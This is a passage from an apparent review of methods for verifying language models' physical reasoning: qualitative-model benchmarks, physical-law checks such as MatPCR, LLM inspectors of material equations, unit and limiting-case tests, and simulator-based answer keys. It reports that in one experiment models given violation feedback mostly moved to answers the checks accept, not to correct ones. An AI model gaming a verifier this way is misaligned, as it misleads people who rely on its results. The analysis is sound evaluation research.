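| Trace faithfulness | How many steps in a set of formal derivations are wrong |

In the plausibility questions, a history lists observations at one or more moments, and a single path through the graph must match all of them. For example, a tank's level might rise by the first moment on one path and fall by the second on another, but a history with both changes is implausible if no single path includes them in that order.

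In the necessity questions, a claim holds if every permitted change that starts with the "if" part true ends with the "then" part true. The generator keeps only claims whose "if" part occurs at least once, because any other claim would hold trivially. In functional recovery, a plan must likewise be safe in every case. It counts as unsafe if any of its possible outcomes is unsafe or can lead to an unsafe state in the next step.

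Trace faithfulness comes closest to checking reasoning. Each step in a trace names a law and a quantity, and lists the signs the quantity could have before and after the law is applied. For the tank, a step might cite $I - O - D = 0$, with both flows positive, and narrow $D$ from "minus, zero or plus" to "plus". That step is wrong because the law allows all three signs. The persuasive answer about the shallow tank contains the same error, but a program can catch it in this form. Free-text traces need other methods because someone first has to find the steps.

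### What the models scored

Gusicuma and Freitas tested nine models. A program extracts each answer, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the key. An answer with any wrong entry counts as wrong. GPT-5.5 answered 60.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.2% for OpenAI's older o3 and 16.9% for DeepSeek-R1. None of the other models scored above 11.3%.

Scores fell as the mechanisms became more complex. The researchers measured complexity separately in each family by counting, for example, the laws to check or the permitted changes to inspect, without using the answer. GPT-5.5 scored 76.1% on the simplest quarter of questions and 38.0% on the most complex. Complex questions also have longer prompts and answers, which accounts for part of the drop. Across all nine models, the odds of a correct answer fell by 56% with each step up in complexity, and by 38% after adjusting for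 length.

One answer can contain dozens of verdicts, so the researchers also scored the verdicts individually. The last column shows the score on individual verdicts for a baseline that always gives the same answer.

| Family | GPT-5.5, whole answer right | GPT-5.5, score on the parts | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| State consistency | 79.7% | 98.4% | 67.5% |
| Transitions | 78.0% | 88.3% | 0% |
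| Trace faithfulness | 75.4% | 75.4% | 4.5% |
| Functional recovery | 62.5% | 87.3% | 37.0% |
| Plausibility | 36.0% | 89.2% | 50.0% |
| Necessity | 23.1% | 65.6% | 50.0% |

The gap is widest for plausibility, where GPT-5.5 judged 89.2% of the histories correctly but got all 32 right in only 36.0% of the sets. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got about 3% of the sets fully right. The errors must therefore cluster, with none on some mechanisms and many on others.

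The necessity result is weaker than it looks. A question normally has two claims that hold and two that don't, which can be arranged in six ways. A model that always marked two claims as holding and two as not, in any order, would therefore get about 17% of the questions right by luck. GPT-5.5's whole-answer score of 23.1% doesn't clearly beat that strategy, because its 95% interval runs from 12.8% to 34.8%. Balanced guessing might also explain why two much weaker models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Llama-3.3-70B, scored 18.1% and 15.6% on these questions, well ahead of o3's 6.2%. GPT-5.5's score on single claims is better evidence that it has some ability here, because the interval starts at 59.5% and guessing gives 50%.

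The answer to a trace faithfulness problem is a single number, the count of wrong steps among 132 or more, so it can't be scored in parts. A model that misses one wrong step and flags one correct step as wrong still gets the right count.

Exact comparison also rejects answers that are in the wrong format. In the plausibility questions, a model must return exactly 32 capital letters, and the scorer does not repair malformed answers. Of the nine models' 10,080 answers, 1,296 were empty or malformed, including 441 from Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.5 had only eight, so this barely affects its score, but the lowest scores partly reflect how well a model follows the format.

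These figures probably understate what newer models can do, and GPT-5.5 ran at low reasoning effort, with one attempt per question and no tools. Gusicuma and Freitas wrote a conventional program that reads only the prompt, rebuilds the problem and solves all 1,120 questions. A model that can write and run code might do the same, and its score would then measure programming more than unaided reasoning.

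### Checking the key

That program's perfect score is weak evidence that the answer key is right, because the program applies the same rules as the generator and uses the same solver. An error in the rules would appear in both. As the researchers acknowledge, the result shows that the prompts are complete and the software is consistent.

They also compared the solver with ordinary numerical simulation, which gives better evidence. They ran 72 simulations of the 18 mechanisms, recorded every distinct state and change of state, and fixed that record before comparing it with the solver's results. This gave 341 observations, 186 of states and 155 of changes. The solver's results directly matched 339 of them. In the other two, a part was moving so slowly that rounding had set its speed to zero while a small force remained, and both matched once the part was treated as moving.

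But this test can only catch an answer key that wrongly calls a state or change impossible, not one that wrongly calls it possible, which is the error that reasoning with signs is prone to. An observed state counts as an agreement if the solver finds any admissible interpretation for it, and an observed change counts if the model's declared transitions contain a path for it. A solver that admitted every state and every change would therefore also have agreed with all 341 observations.

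Gusicuma and Freitas acknowledge part of this limit when they state that finite runs cannot confirm that something is possible if no run showed it. Half of the plausibility labels and about half of the necessity labels depend on whether an example exists, so this gap affects much of the benchmark. Most of the histories are only one or two steps long, which probably allows fewer false branches than a long simulation would.

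One numerical run is enough to confirm a "possible" label, so a builder could search for a run that supports each such label. The 72 simulations varied the starting conditions but not the properties of the parts, such as the stiffness of a spring. A search should vary those too, because the sign laws describe every device of that design. If the search finds no supporting run, the label stays in doubt, and the builder could drop the question.

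### What the method cannot grade

Every answer in the key depends on the laws chosen for the model. Brown and de Kleer warned that a modeller can build the answer into these laws by accident. Their example is a light switch with the law "if the switch is on, current flows", which is true in most offices but false when a second switch in series is off. They therefore required that the law for a part not presume how the whole device works. For the tank, "an open tap raises the level" would break this principle and reproduce the bad answer key exactly. They also conceded that no description is free of assumptions, and advised stating those that apply to a whole class of devices. The tank model assumes no leaks, no evaporation and no overflow.

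The method also doesn't account for how likely each outcome is. Kuipers gives the example of two tanks joined by a pipe, with water running from the full one into the empty one. His program finds three outcomes: the water settles with both tanks partly full, the second tank overflows, or the water settles just as the second tank becomes exactly full. The third requires a perfect coincidence, but the program lists it no differently from the others. A steady level in the tank with both valves open is a similar case. A verifier that requires every possible outcome will mark down a sensible engineer who leaves out such unlikely ones.

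Three signs are too few for some questions. A swing that dies away and one that grows both alternate between plus and minus, so a program with only these values cannot tell them apart, as Kuipers showed. QSIM can distinguish them because it creates new reference values as it runs, such as the height of the last swing. Other subjects need different formal systems. *QSTRBench* (2026), for example, tests 32 language models on nine systems for reasoning about space and time.

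The largest gap is open explanation, which MechReasoner doesn't attempt to grade. Some of its prompts include a space for a rationale, but the scorer discards it. A solver can prove that the level must rise when the drain is closed, and Brown and de Kleer regard such a proof as a kind of explanation, though one without causes. The law $I - O - D = 0$ doesn't specify which of its three quantities causes which. With the drain closed, a running tap implies a rising level and a rising level implies a running tap. A check based only on that law would therefore accept both "the level is rising because the tap is running" and "the tap is running because the level is rising".

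## Testing a model's claims against physical law

A qualitative model lists what a system can do before anyone answers a question about it. A law check tests one claim in the answer against physical law, so its builder doesn't have to describe the whole system. But it is less conclusive, because it can seldom show that a claim is right.

### From a claim to a verdict

A law check has four steps:

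1. Extract a claim from the trace. The claim has to name a quantity and give it a value, a category or a direction, as in "the first peak is at 28.7 degrees" or "this crystal is a metal".
2. Select the law and the data that it needs. The data should come from the question or a trusted source, because a model may have altered the facts in its own trace.
3. Set a tolerance, the largest disagreement that still counts as a match. It should cover ordinary errors of reading and measurement, and the builder should choose it before seeing any results.
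4. Return pass, fail or abstain. The program should abstain if the trace contains no testable claim, if the data are missing, or if the reference value lies too close to a boundary.

The first step is easier if models write claims in a form a program can find. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) suggests training them to state intermediate claims that a checker can evaluate with little computation. Its checks take about 22 to 25 milliseconds each, and most of the overhead comes from the model revising its reasoning afterwards.

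X-ray diffraction makes a good worked example. The atoms in a crystal lie in parallel layers, and X-rays reflect strongly only at angles where the reflections from successive layers reinforce one another. Bragg's law gives these angles:

$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $d$ is the distance between layers, and $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Instruments report $2\theta$, the angle by which the beam changes direction.

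Silicon has layers 3.136 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the usual copper source emits X-rays with a wavelength of 1.5406 ångströms. The first peak therefore lies near 28.4 degrees:

$$\sin\theta = \frac{1.5406}{2 \times 3.136} = 0.2456, \qquad \theta = 14.22^\circ, \qquad 2\theta = 28.44^\circ$$

Suppose a question asks for the angle of silicon's first peak, and the check accepts any angle close enough to a silicon peak.

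| Claimed angle | Nearest silicon peak | 0.5° tolerance | 0.1° tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4° | 28.44° | Pass | Pass |
| 28.7° | 28.44° | Pass | Fail |
| 40.0° | 47.30° | Fail | Fail |
| 47.3° | 47.30° | Pass | Pass |

Whether the claim of 28.7 degrees is acceptable depends on the tolerance. The claim of 40 degrees would need layers 2.25 ångströms apart, and silicon has no reflecting layers with that spacing. The last claim, 47.3 degrees, passes even the strict test, but it is wrong because that angle is the second peak. To catch this error, the check must also take into account which peak the question asks about.

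The same tolerance can also be strict for one crystal and loose for another. Silicon has six peaks between 20 and 90 degrees, so an angle picked at random from that range passes the 0.5-degree test about 9% of the time. For a crystal with 30 well-separated peaks, it would pass about 43% of the time.

A program can use Bragg's law to check the direction of a change without any numbers. If a crystal expands when heated, the spacing $d$ between its atomic planes grows, so $\sin\theta$ has to shrink and every peak moves to a lower angle. The program can therefore reject the claim that the peaks move to higher angles for any crystal that expands when heated.

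### MatPCR's six checks

Kurban and colleagues combined six checks into a benchmark called MatPCR, released in September 2026. Models answer questions about a plot, a micrograph, or a written description of a crystal. A program then extracts the claim from each answer and tests it. Nobody has to label the correct answers, because the reference data come from public measurements and from the Materials Project, a database of computed material properties.

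| Claim | What the program tests | Tolerance or boundary | Flags that a person confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of an X-ray peak | Whether the crystal has a reflection there | 0.5° | 77.2% |
| Size of a feature in an electron micrograph | Whether the feature would fit in the image | The width of the image | 88.6% |
| Position of a peak in a Raman spectrum | Whether the measured spectrum has a real peak there | 5 cm⁻¹ | 92.7% |
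| Stable or unstable | Computed energy above the most stable mixture of the same elements | 0.05 eV per atom | 95.3% |
| Metal or nonmetal | Computed band gap, the energy that frees an electron to carry current | Metal up to 0.05 eV, nonmetal from 0.20 eV, abstain between | 94.7% |
| Magnetic or not, and how strongly | Computed net magnetisation per atom | 0.05 Bohr magnetons; strength within a factor of ten | 92.2% |

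(A Raman spectrum shows how a material changes the colour of laser light that it scatters. Chemists measure the change in units of cm⁻¹.)

The micrograph check uses the scale bar to test a claimed particle size. If a bar marked 100 nanometres is 200 pixels long, each pixel covers half a nanometre, and an image 2,000 pixels wide shows 1,000 nanometres. A claimed size of 10 micrometres (10,000 nanometres) fails, and any size up to 1,000 nanometres passes.

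The last three checks are the most relevant to qualitative problems because their answers are mainly categories. They are also the least like tests of a physical law, since each compares the claim with a value that the Materials Project computed by density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave in a material. The common versions of this method underestimate band gaps, which is one reason for the abstention range. In a sample of 3,000 materials, 125 fell within that range. But nonmetals with a computed gap below 0.05 eV are still classified as metals.

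The benchmark's main score is the physical-consistency rate:

$$\text{PCR} = \frac{\text{checkable answers with no violation}}{\text{all checkable answers}}$$

Kurban and colleagues describe this as a measure of a whole chain of reasoning, and the formula allows for several claims per answer. In MatPCR, though, every scored answer contains exactly one checkable claim. Answers without one are left out of the calculation, which can hide how often a model fails to give a checkable answer. GPT-4o, for example, gave one to only 44 of its 90 questions about Raman spectra. In a later trial, it gave a checkable answer to 7 of 15 such questions with the original wording and to all 15 with new wording.

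Nine models, all now behind the leading ones, produced 4,472 checkable answers. Their overall rates ranged from 0.555 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to 0.774 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. Newer or more expensive models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.655, compared with 0.656 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.6-Sol, the flagship of its generation, scored 0.770, slightly below Terra.

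The overall rate combines checks of very different difficulty. Scores ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 on micrographs, where the check is loose, and from 0.07 to 0.83 on Raman spectra. Scores on the three database checks combined ranged from 0.64 to 0.74, but a model can score well on such checks by favoring the most common answer. In a separate test of stability claims, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called nearly every material unstable, so it was right about 81 of the 82 unstable materials and none of the 8 stable ones.

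Many of the violations came from misreading figures rather than misunderstanding physics. Kurban and colleagues traced 70.5% of the confirmed diffraction violations to misread gridlines or axis scales. On micrographs, the most common causes were misread scale-bar units (37.6%) and faulty unit conversions (23.7%). A low score may therefore reflect trouble reading plots, and a benchmark that gave models the same data as text could produce a different ranking.

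### How good the checks were

Before testing the models, Kurban and colleagues tested the checks by planting violations in real reference data, in 10%, 30% and 50% of cases. Every check found every planted violation. This is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of error the researchers thought to plant.

They also reviewed real cases that the checks had flagged, at least 100 for each check. The share confirmed as violations ranged from 77.2% for diffraction to 95.3% for stability. Only one person reviewed each set, so agreement between reviewers wasn't measured. The review also left out answers that had passed, so it can't show how many violations the checks missed. The researchers would need to review those answers too before applying their formula for how a check's errors distort the reported rate.

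Of the 23 diffraction flags that the reviewer rejected, 16 were within one degree of a real peak, just outside the tolerance. A wider tolerance would remove many of these mistaken flags but accept more wrong answers. The tolerance also affects comparisons between models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on diffraction than the commercial models as a group at 0.25 degrees, but worse at 1.0 degree. Anyone reporting scores from a physical-law check should probably give them at several tolerances.

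Two of the checks had deeper problems, and Kurban and colleagues had to revise them during the project.

The first version of the Raman check looked for the highest value in a window around the claimed position. Every window has a highest value, even on a slope with no peak, so this test was too permissive on noisy spectra with a drifting baseline. The revised check requires a point that is higher than the curve on both sides and stands out by at least a set fraction of the spectrum's full range. After the revision, the share of flags that a reviewer confirmed rose from 72.8% to 92.7%, and the same models all scored substantially lower on spectra.

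The magnetism check originally tested whether a material's computed magnetisation was exactly zero. Computed values are rarely exact, so the check gave wrong results for 82 of 3,000 materials whose magnetisation was close to zero. The final version treats any magnetisation below a small per-atom threshold as zero. It also ignores the sign, because reversing every spin changes the sign but not the material's physical state.

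The magnetism check is still ambiguous for antiferromagnets, in which the atoms are magnetic but their contributions cancel, leaving a net magnetisation near zero. Calling such a material magnetic is defensible, but the check could flag that answer as wrong. The question should therefore specify net magnetisation.

### Consistent but wrong

A wrong claim can pass a check against physical law, so Kurban and colleagues also scored 920 answers from four models for accuracy, using stricter criteria. For example, a claimed diffraction peak had to be within 0.1 degrees of the nearest true peak. Accuracy and consistency disagreed on 22.2% of answers, averaged over the models and three types of question.

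The size and direction of the disagreement depended on the question. In the worst diffraction result, 36 of one model's 62 answers were inaccurate but consistent, like the claim of 28.7 degrees for silicon. On stability, the disagreement came mainly from different definitions. The Materials Project calls a material stable only if no mixture of the same elements has a lower energy, whereas the check allows a margin of 0.05 eV per atom. The two definitions gave different results for 571 of 3,000 materials. A model that called one of these materials "unstable" was right by the strict definition but failed the check.

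Before the Raman check was fixed, the average disagreement was 41.8%, so nearly half of it had come from a flaw in one check.

Kurban and colleagues then tried using the checks to correct the models' answers. When a claim about a diffraction pattern or a spectrum failed, they told the model about the violation and let it revise its answer up to twice. They left out the other checks, partly because a message about the scale bar would have revealed the conversion factor. The consistency rate rose for all four models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most, from 0.373 to 0.639, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained the least, from 0.338 to 0.439. Simply asking the models to double-check or reconsider their answers made no significant difference.

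No answer that passed at first failed later, but those answers were never revised, because the procedure stops as soon as an answer passes.

Most of the revised answers were incorrect. After the feedback, accuracy was 29.8% on diffraction and 9.9% on spectra. The published figures imply that 311 of the 545 final answers passed the checks but only 104 were accurate. Kurban and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from models moving to values that the checks accept rather than to correct ones.

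That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The accuracy of the 89 answers that changed from fail to pass would settle the question, but they report accuracy only after the feedback and for all the answers together. Some of the inaccurate answers may also have been nearly right. Still, anyone who uses a law check as feedback or as a training reward should track accuracy separately.

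Checking a claim against physical law requires reference data, which a user may not have. Kurban and colleagues therefore trained a language model with half a billion parameters to predict, from the question and response alone, whether a check would find a violation. They measured how often the model ranked a random violating answer as more likely to fail than a random clean one, where guessing gives 50%. It did so 85% of the time on new examples of the six types of claim it was trained on. When they left one type out of training and tested on that type, results ranged from 44% to 58%, and none was reliably better than chance.

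An earlier version had seemed to transfer well to magnetism, scoring 87%. The researchers traced this result to answers about the same material appearing in both the training and test data. When they removed the overlap, the score fell to 50%. The model seems to have learned what each type of violation looks like rather than how to recognise bad physics in general, though a larger model trained on more types might do better.

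The alternatives were no better on the familiar types. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, used as a general-purpose judge, scored 45%. A check based on the answering model's own confidence scored 32%, because the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

### Inspecting material equations

*LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) directly compared an AI inspector with numerical checks. One language model, the Creator, wrote programs that predict how rubber, brain tissue and skin respond to stretching. A second, the Inspector, read the code and judged whether it obeyed nine physical constraints. If the Inspector flagged a violation, the Creator had to revise the program.

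The researchers also tested the programs numerically, by running them on many sampled deformations.

| Constraint | Numerical test |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic consistency | Deform the material around a closed loop; the net work must be zero |
| Stress symmetry | The table of stresses must be the same when rows and columns are swapped |
| Objectivity | Rotating the deformed sample must not change its stored energy |
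| Material symmetry | Rotating the material before deforming it must not change the energy, if its structure looks the same afterwards |
| Polyconvexity | A weaker condition for stability must hold in many states and directions |
| Growth | No test, because these materials cannot change volume |
| Energy normalisation | The stored energy must be zero when nothing is deformed |
| Stress normalisation | The stress must be zero when nothing is deformed |
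| Non-negative energy | The stored energy must not fall below zero in any sampled state |

When Claude Opus 4.7 was given only the code, 97% of the programs it flagged as violating physics passed every numerical test. Only one of the flagged programs that the researchers kept for analysis broke a constraint, which implies that they kept about 30 to 40. Most of the mistaken flags concerned stability, which is hard to judge by reading code.

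Real violations were rare with Opus, so even a fairly good inspector could have raised mostly false alarms. But Opus's approvals were not much more informative than its flags, since about 5% of the approved programs broke a constraint, compared with 3% of the flagged ones. Adding the Inspector raised the share of exported programs that passed every test from 90% to 95%. With about 120 programs in each group, the difference is about six programs and could be due to chance.

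Kimi K2.5, an open model, instead flagged a program mainly when it found a clear problem, and 63% of the programs it flagged did violate a constraint. Only 60% of the programs it approved passed the tests, though this was up from 47% with no Inspector.

Tacke and colleagues consider Opus's caution desirable because an unfounded flag only leads to another revision. In a benchmark, the same caution would be a serious fault because each unfounded flag would mark a correct answer wrong.

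In another version of the experiment, the Inspector could run the numerical tests itself but was told to use them only when unsure. Kimi's share of sound programs rose to 83%. Opus's fell from 95% to 93%, and the researchers found that it was sometimes wrongly confident and skipped the test that would have caught the error. If a numerical test takes little compute, running it every time makes more sense than leaving the choice to a model.

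In the numerical tests, a violation is a conclusive counterexample, but a pass means only that the program found no violation in the states it sampled. Tacke and colleagues argue that because these equations are smooth, a violation would normally spread over a whole region, where a dense sample would find it. This argument is good for this kind of program but would be weaker for a mechanism with sudden changes, such as a valve that sticks in one position.

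### Conservation laws, units and limiting cases

*CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark of condensed matter physics, recommends checking conservation laws, units, and boundary or limiting cases. These checks apply more widely than comparison with a diffraction pattern, which isn't available for most physics questions.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, automated the first of these for textbook problems. They collected 147 general laws from worked solutions and had a language model turn the relevant ones into a set of tests for each problem. The tests for 1,080 problems cost $5.35 in total. Unlike MatPCR's checks, these tests depend on reference solutions, which the language model uses to decide what to test.

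The model being tested writes its solution as structured steps, and a second model translates these into a program. Tests then check whether the program's results obey physical laws, whether its intermediate and final values agree, and whether its outputs change correctly when an input changes. In one problem, a ball moves along an arc through an electric field. The test increases the arc's radius by 10%, adjusts the quantities that depend on it, and reruns the program. The final speed should rise by about 5%, because it is proportional to the square root of the radius.

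This last kind of test suits qualitative problems especially well because it checks what happens when an input changes, which is what a claim such as "a larger radius gives a higher speed" describes.

Conservation checks need the original facts of the problem. In the same arc problem, a model misread the geometry and derived a negative value for the square of a speed, which is impossible. It then set the electric field to zero, which removed the contradiction, without going back to look for the mistake. A check that took the field's value from the trace could have passed this solution.

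The tests gave full credit to 89.7% of the solutions that had correct answers and ran successfully, and rejected 4.9% outright. These figures exclude technical failures, which were common. Of all solutions, 19.4% scored zero, mostly because the translated program crashed or its variable names didn't match those the tests expected. Yang and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 15.8%.

Two of their examples show how such errors arise. In one, a model solved a problem about a gas cycle correctly but failed four of nine tests because it counted work done on the gas as positive, while the tests counted work done by the gas. In the other, a model calculated the bandwidth of an electrical circuit correctly but wrote the expression for it as $R/(2L)$ instead of $R/L$. The answer passed because the tests checked only the calculated value. Checking trends would also have missed the error,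 since a wrong constant factor doesn't change any trend.

Units are simpler to check. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) represents each quantity's dimensions as a list of exponents. If the list gives length, time and mass in that order, a speed is $(1, -1, 0)$ and a pressure is $(-1, -2, 1)$. Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, and taking a square root halves each exponent. Two quantities can be added or subtracted only if their lists match. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) describes a program that stops with an error when the lists don't match.

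In the tank, the inflow is a volume per unit of time, $(3, -1, 0)$, while the level's rate of change is a speed, $(1, -1, 0)$. A trace that subtracts one from the other is wrong, because the flow must first be divided by the tank's cross-sectional area.

A limiting case sets a quantity to an extreme value where the answer is obvious. Suppose water enters the tank at a rate $I$ and leaves through a drain of area $a$ at a speed of $\sqrt{2gh}$, where $h$ is the depth and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The flows balance when $I = a\sqrt{2gh}$, which gives a depth of $I^2/(2ga^2)$. This depth should approach zero when there is almost no inflow and become very large when the drain is extremely narrow.

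| Claimed balance height | Units | Limiting cases | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I^2/(2ga^2)$ | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| $I^2/(ga^2)$ | Pass | Pass | No, twice too high |
| $I^2/(2ga)$ | Fail | Pass | No |
| $ga^3/I^2$ | Pass | Fail | No |

Neither check can catch the error in the second formula, because the error is a number without units. This may not matter for a qualitative question. For example, the second formula gives the right answer about whether a wider drain lowers the balance level.

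Checking arithmetic and units doesn't establish that quantities are physically plausible, so their sizes need a separate check. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026), a system that writes physics problems, can produce one with correct arithmetic and units in which a car accelerates at 20 times the acceleration due to gravity. The system limits the range of each quantity to reduce such cases.

Algebra software can test individual steps in a derivation. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model check candidate solutions step by step, writing a short program to verify each calculation where it could. They used the results to choose among 50 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro at each of 11 research-level problems. This method solved six problems, compared with four for choosing the most common answer and three for asking the model directly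 which solutions were correct. Only seven problems had a correct attempt among the 50, so six is close to the maximum, although 11 problems is a small sample.

The software could handle standard algebra and calculus but only some approximations and limits. It could not verify general tensor calculations, which relativity requires, or advanced path integrals, which quantum field theory uses. Gao and colleagues found that their verifier sometimes penalised correct steps because it couldn't check them, when it should have abstained.

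### Claims that no law settles

Checking against physical law can't settle some qualitative claims, even with perfect data and software. For the tank with both valves open, "the level rises" is consistent with conservation of water, so a law check can't reject it. Refuting the stronger claim that "the level must rise" requires a qualitative model or a simulator.

Other claims depend on a cutoff that someone chooses. Physical law doesn't determine how far above the lowest energy a material can be and still count as "stable", or how small a band gap makes something a "metal". If a question includes the cutoff, a program can apply it. Otherwise, two correct answers can contradict each other, as they did for 19% of the materials in the stability comparison.

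Before checking an answer against a law, someone also has to judge whether the law applies to the problem, for example whether friction is small enough to ignore or a gas is close enough to ideal. A model can make a poor choice at this stage and then reason correctly from it. *Physics Supernova* (2025), which describes an AI system for physics olympiad problems, notes that the step from a problem in words to physical formulas still lacks reliable automatic verification.

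Explanations are the hardest to check. A model asked why the water level in the tank is rising might answer that water is nearly incompressible, the tank is steel, and the drain is at the bottom. Each statement could be true and pass its own check, but together they would not explain the rise.

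## Using simulators and invented laws as the source of truth

A simulator is a program that calculates how a system with given properties behaves. For example, given a tank, two flow rates and a starting depth, it returns the depth a minute later. A law check can usually only reject a claim, but a simulator produces an answer, so a benchmark builder can use it to write the answer key. A simulator can also run invented laws, under which an answer memorised from a textbook is wrong.

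### Keys computed from real physics

*THERMOQA* (Düzkar, 2026) takes most of the answers to its 293 engineering questions from CoolProp, a software library of fluid properties. Of the questions, 110 are about the properties of a fluid in a given state, 101 are about one component, such as a turbine, and 82 are about a whole power or refrigeration cycle. Models answer without tools, and a program generally accepts a number within 2% of the reference value. Of the six models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest (94.1%) and MiniMax M2.5 scored lowest (73.0%).

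The lookup questions mostly test memory. For water at 402°C and 25.3 megapascals, one model interpolated between textbook values and was 27% off, because water's properties change steeply there. When Düzkar let models call CoolProp in a preliminary test, lookup scores rose to nearly 100% and cycle scores barely changed. The only qualitative answer is the name of the fluid's phase, such as "superheated vapor", which a program compares with a list of accepted names.

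*PhysMent* gives models 26 tools for experimenting on scenes in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid bodies move and collide. They can push an object, advance time, read a velocity or add a new body. Each model had between 5 and 20 rounds to work on each of the 105 scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, 66.7% with 20 rounds, up from 29.5% with 5. GPT-5.5 stayed near 50% however many rounds it had.

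A correct answer in PhysMent doesn't prove that the model learned it from an experiment. DeepSeek R1 had the third-highest average accuracy, but only about half of the numbers in its reasoning came from a tool. In one scene, Qwen 3.5 failed to set a pendulum swinging, so it used the textbook formula instead of the simulator, and its answer was within the 5% tolerance.

Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, generated physics questions from simulations. Their system, Sim2Reason, joins parts such as blocks and pulleys at random, runs the scene in MuJoCo and turns the recorded values into questions, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. Other questions omit a mass that the model must infer, or replace the numbers with symbols.

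They then trained models on the numerical questions, rewarding answers within 5% of the simulated value. Qwen2.5-32B's score on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose from 19.8% to 25.2%, a gain of about four problems. Models ranked in much the same order on the simulated questions as on the olympiad problems, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical order. Developers could therefore use generated questions to compare models, at least in mechanics.

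### How approximations enter the key

A simulated answer depends on modelling choices that the question may not mention. CoolProp treats air as a mixture of real gases, and its values for enthalpy (a measure of heat content) differ from textbook ideal-gas values by about 126 kilojoules per kilogram. A model that had learned the textbook values would have been marked wrong, so Düzkar computed the answers for air from formulas that match a standard textbook.

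Enthalpy also has no natural zero, so each table sets one by convention. Düzkar's questions about a common refrigerant specify the convention, but some models still gave values shifted by a constant. Comparing two states cancels the shift, so an answer key that records only whether enthalpy rises or falls avoids this problem. For example, "Does the enthalpy rise across the compressor?" has the same answer under every convention.

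Other approximations can change a direction. Most simulators advance in small steps of time and assume that rates stay constant within each step. Suppose the tap alone would raise the tank's level by one metre a minute, and the drain lowers it by one metre a minute for every metre of depth. The depth $h$ then obeys

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 1 - h$$

An empty tank fills towards a depth of one metre and never passes it. The simplest simulator computes each new depth as $h + \Delta t\,(1 - h)$, where $h$ is the current depth and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step.

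| Step length | Simulated depth in metres, step by step | Apparent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | 0, 0.50, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 | Always rises |
| 1.5 minutes | 0, 1.50, 0.75, 1.13, 0.94 | Rises, falls, rises, falls |

An answer key based on the longer step would wrongly label the level as sometimes falling. The builder can catch this error by halving the step and checking whether the label changes.

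Orderings need a margin too. If each simulated speed could be off by 5%, speeds of 100 and 108 might really be 104 and 103, and the answer key would list the wrong object as faster. A builder should drop such cases or label them too close to call.

A simulation can also stop matching the question. For example, a block might hit a pulley or slide off its ramp, which the question would not mention. Sim2Reason looks for sudden jumps in acceleration and discards the recording from that point on.

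Some PhysMent scenes have a more basic error, in which the simulation contradicts the written key. PhysMent describes its answers as verified by the physics engine rather than by a human-written key, but each scene also has a stored answer. One question asks which of two blocks will travel further after the same push, and the stored answer is the low-friction block. Someone had entered the friction values wrongly, so in the simulation the "high friction" block moved 4 metres and the other 0.1 metres. Kimi K-2.5 reported what it had measured, with a note that the result made no physical sense, and got no credit.

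In another scene, the question gives a disc a mass of 2 kilograms, but the engine calculated 3.14 kilograms from the disc's size and density. GPT-5.5 used the engine's value and failed. A third question asks which rope is under more tension, but the stored answer is the number of the heavier weight, so GLM-5 was marked wrong for naming the right rope. A builder could catch all three errors by solving each scene with the tools the models get and comparing the result with the stored answer.

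The scoring rules are also approximate. Düzkar at first accepted any value within 0.5 of the reference, which let through efficiencies (numbers between 0 and 1) that were more than 20% wrong. He then tightened the limit for such quantities to 0.02. ThermoQA also extracts each answer in two ways and keeps whichever matches the key. This prevents some extraction errors from lowering a model's score, but it can credit a number that the model did not give as its final answer.

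Even an accurate answer key can reward bad reasoning. In some of the generated scenes, a model could treat two moving bodies as one and still get the right number. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore removed one part of each scene at a time, or glued a joint, and ran the simulation again. If the answer stayed the same, they dropped the question. This filter removed about 15% of the questions. Training raised the smallest model's olympiad score from 5.7% to 13.2% with the filter, but only to 7.1% without it.

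The same filter would be too strict for questions about direction. There are only three possible labels, so removing a part will often leave the label unchanged even if the part matters. A better approach would be to look for removals that change the label and ask about both versions of the scene, as QuaRTz does with its reversed questions.

### Three worlds with other laws

A simulator of real physics gives the same answers as textbooks, so a model's agreement with it doesn't show whether the model reasoned or recalled the answer. Davidson and colleagues solved this problem for single facts by inventing the facts. Zhang (2026) similarly invented laws of motion in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, using written descriptions rather than a running simulation.

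| World | Law | One thing an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A push sets a body's speed, not its acceleration | A block stops the instant the pull on it ends |
| Aristotelian mechanics | Heavy bodies fall faster, forced motion needs a mover, and each substance has a natural direction | A flame points upward even when the candle lies on its side |
| Decay World | Every directly measured quantity loses 1% of its value each second, without friction or any other cause | A spring's swing in a vacuum shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds |

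Aristotelian mechanics is a real historical theory. It appears many times in models' training data, nearly always described as a mistake, so models have to disregard that judgment to reason by its laws.

Each trial takes a model through four stages:

1. Induction. The model reads 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and proposes as few rules as possible to explain them. It may not use certain modern terms, such as "acceleration" or "energy", even to deny that they apply.
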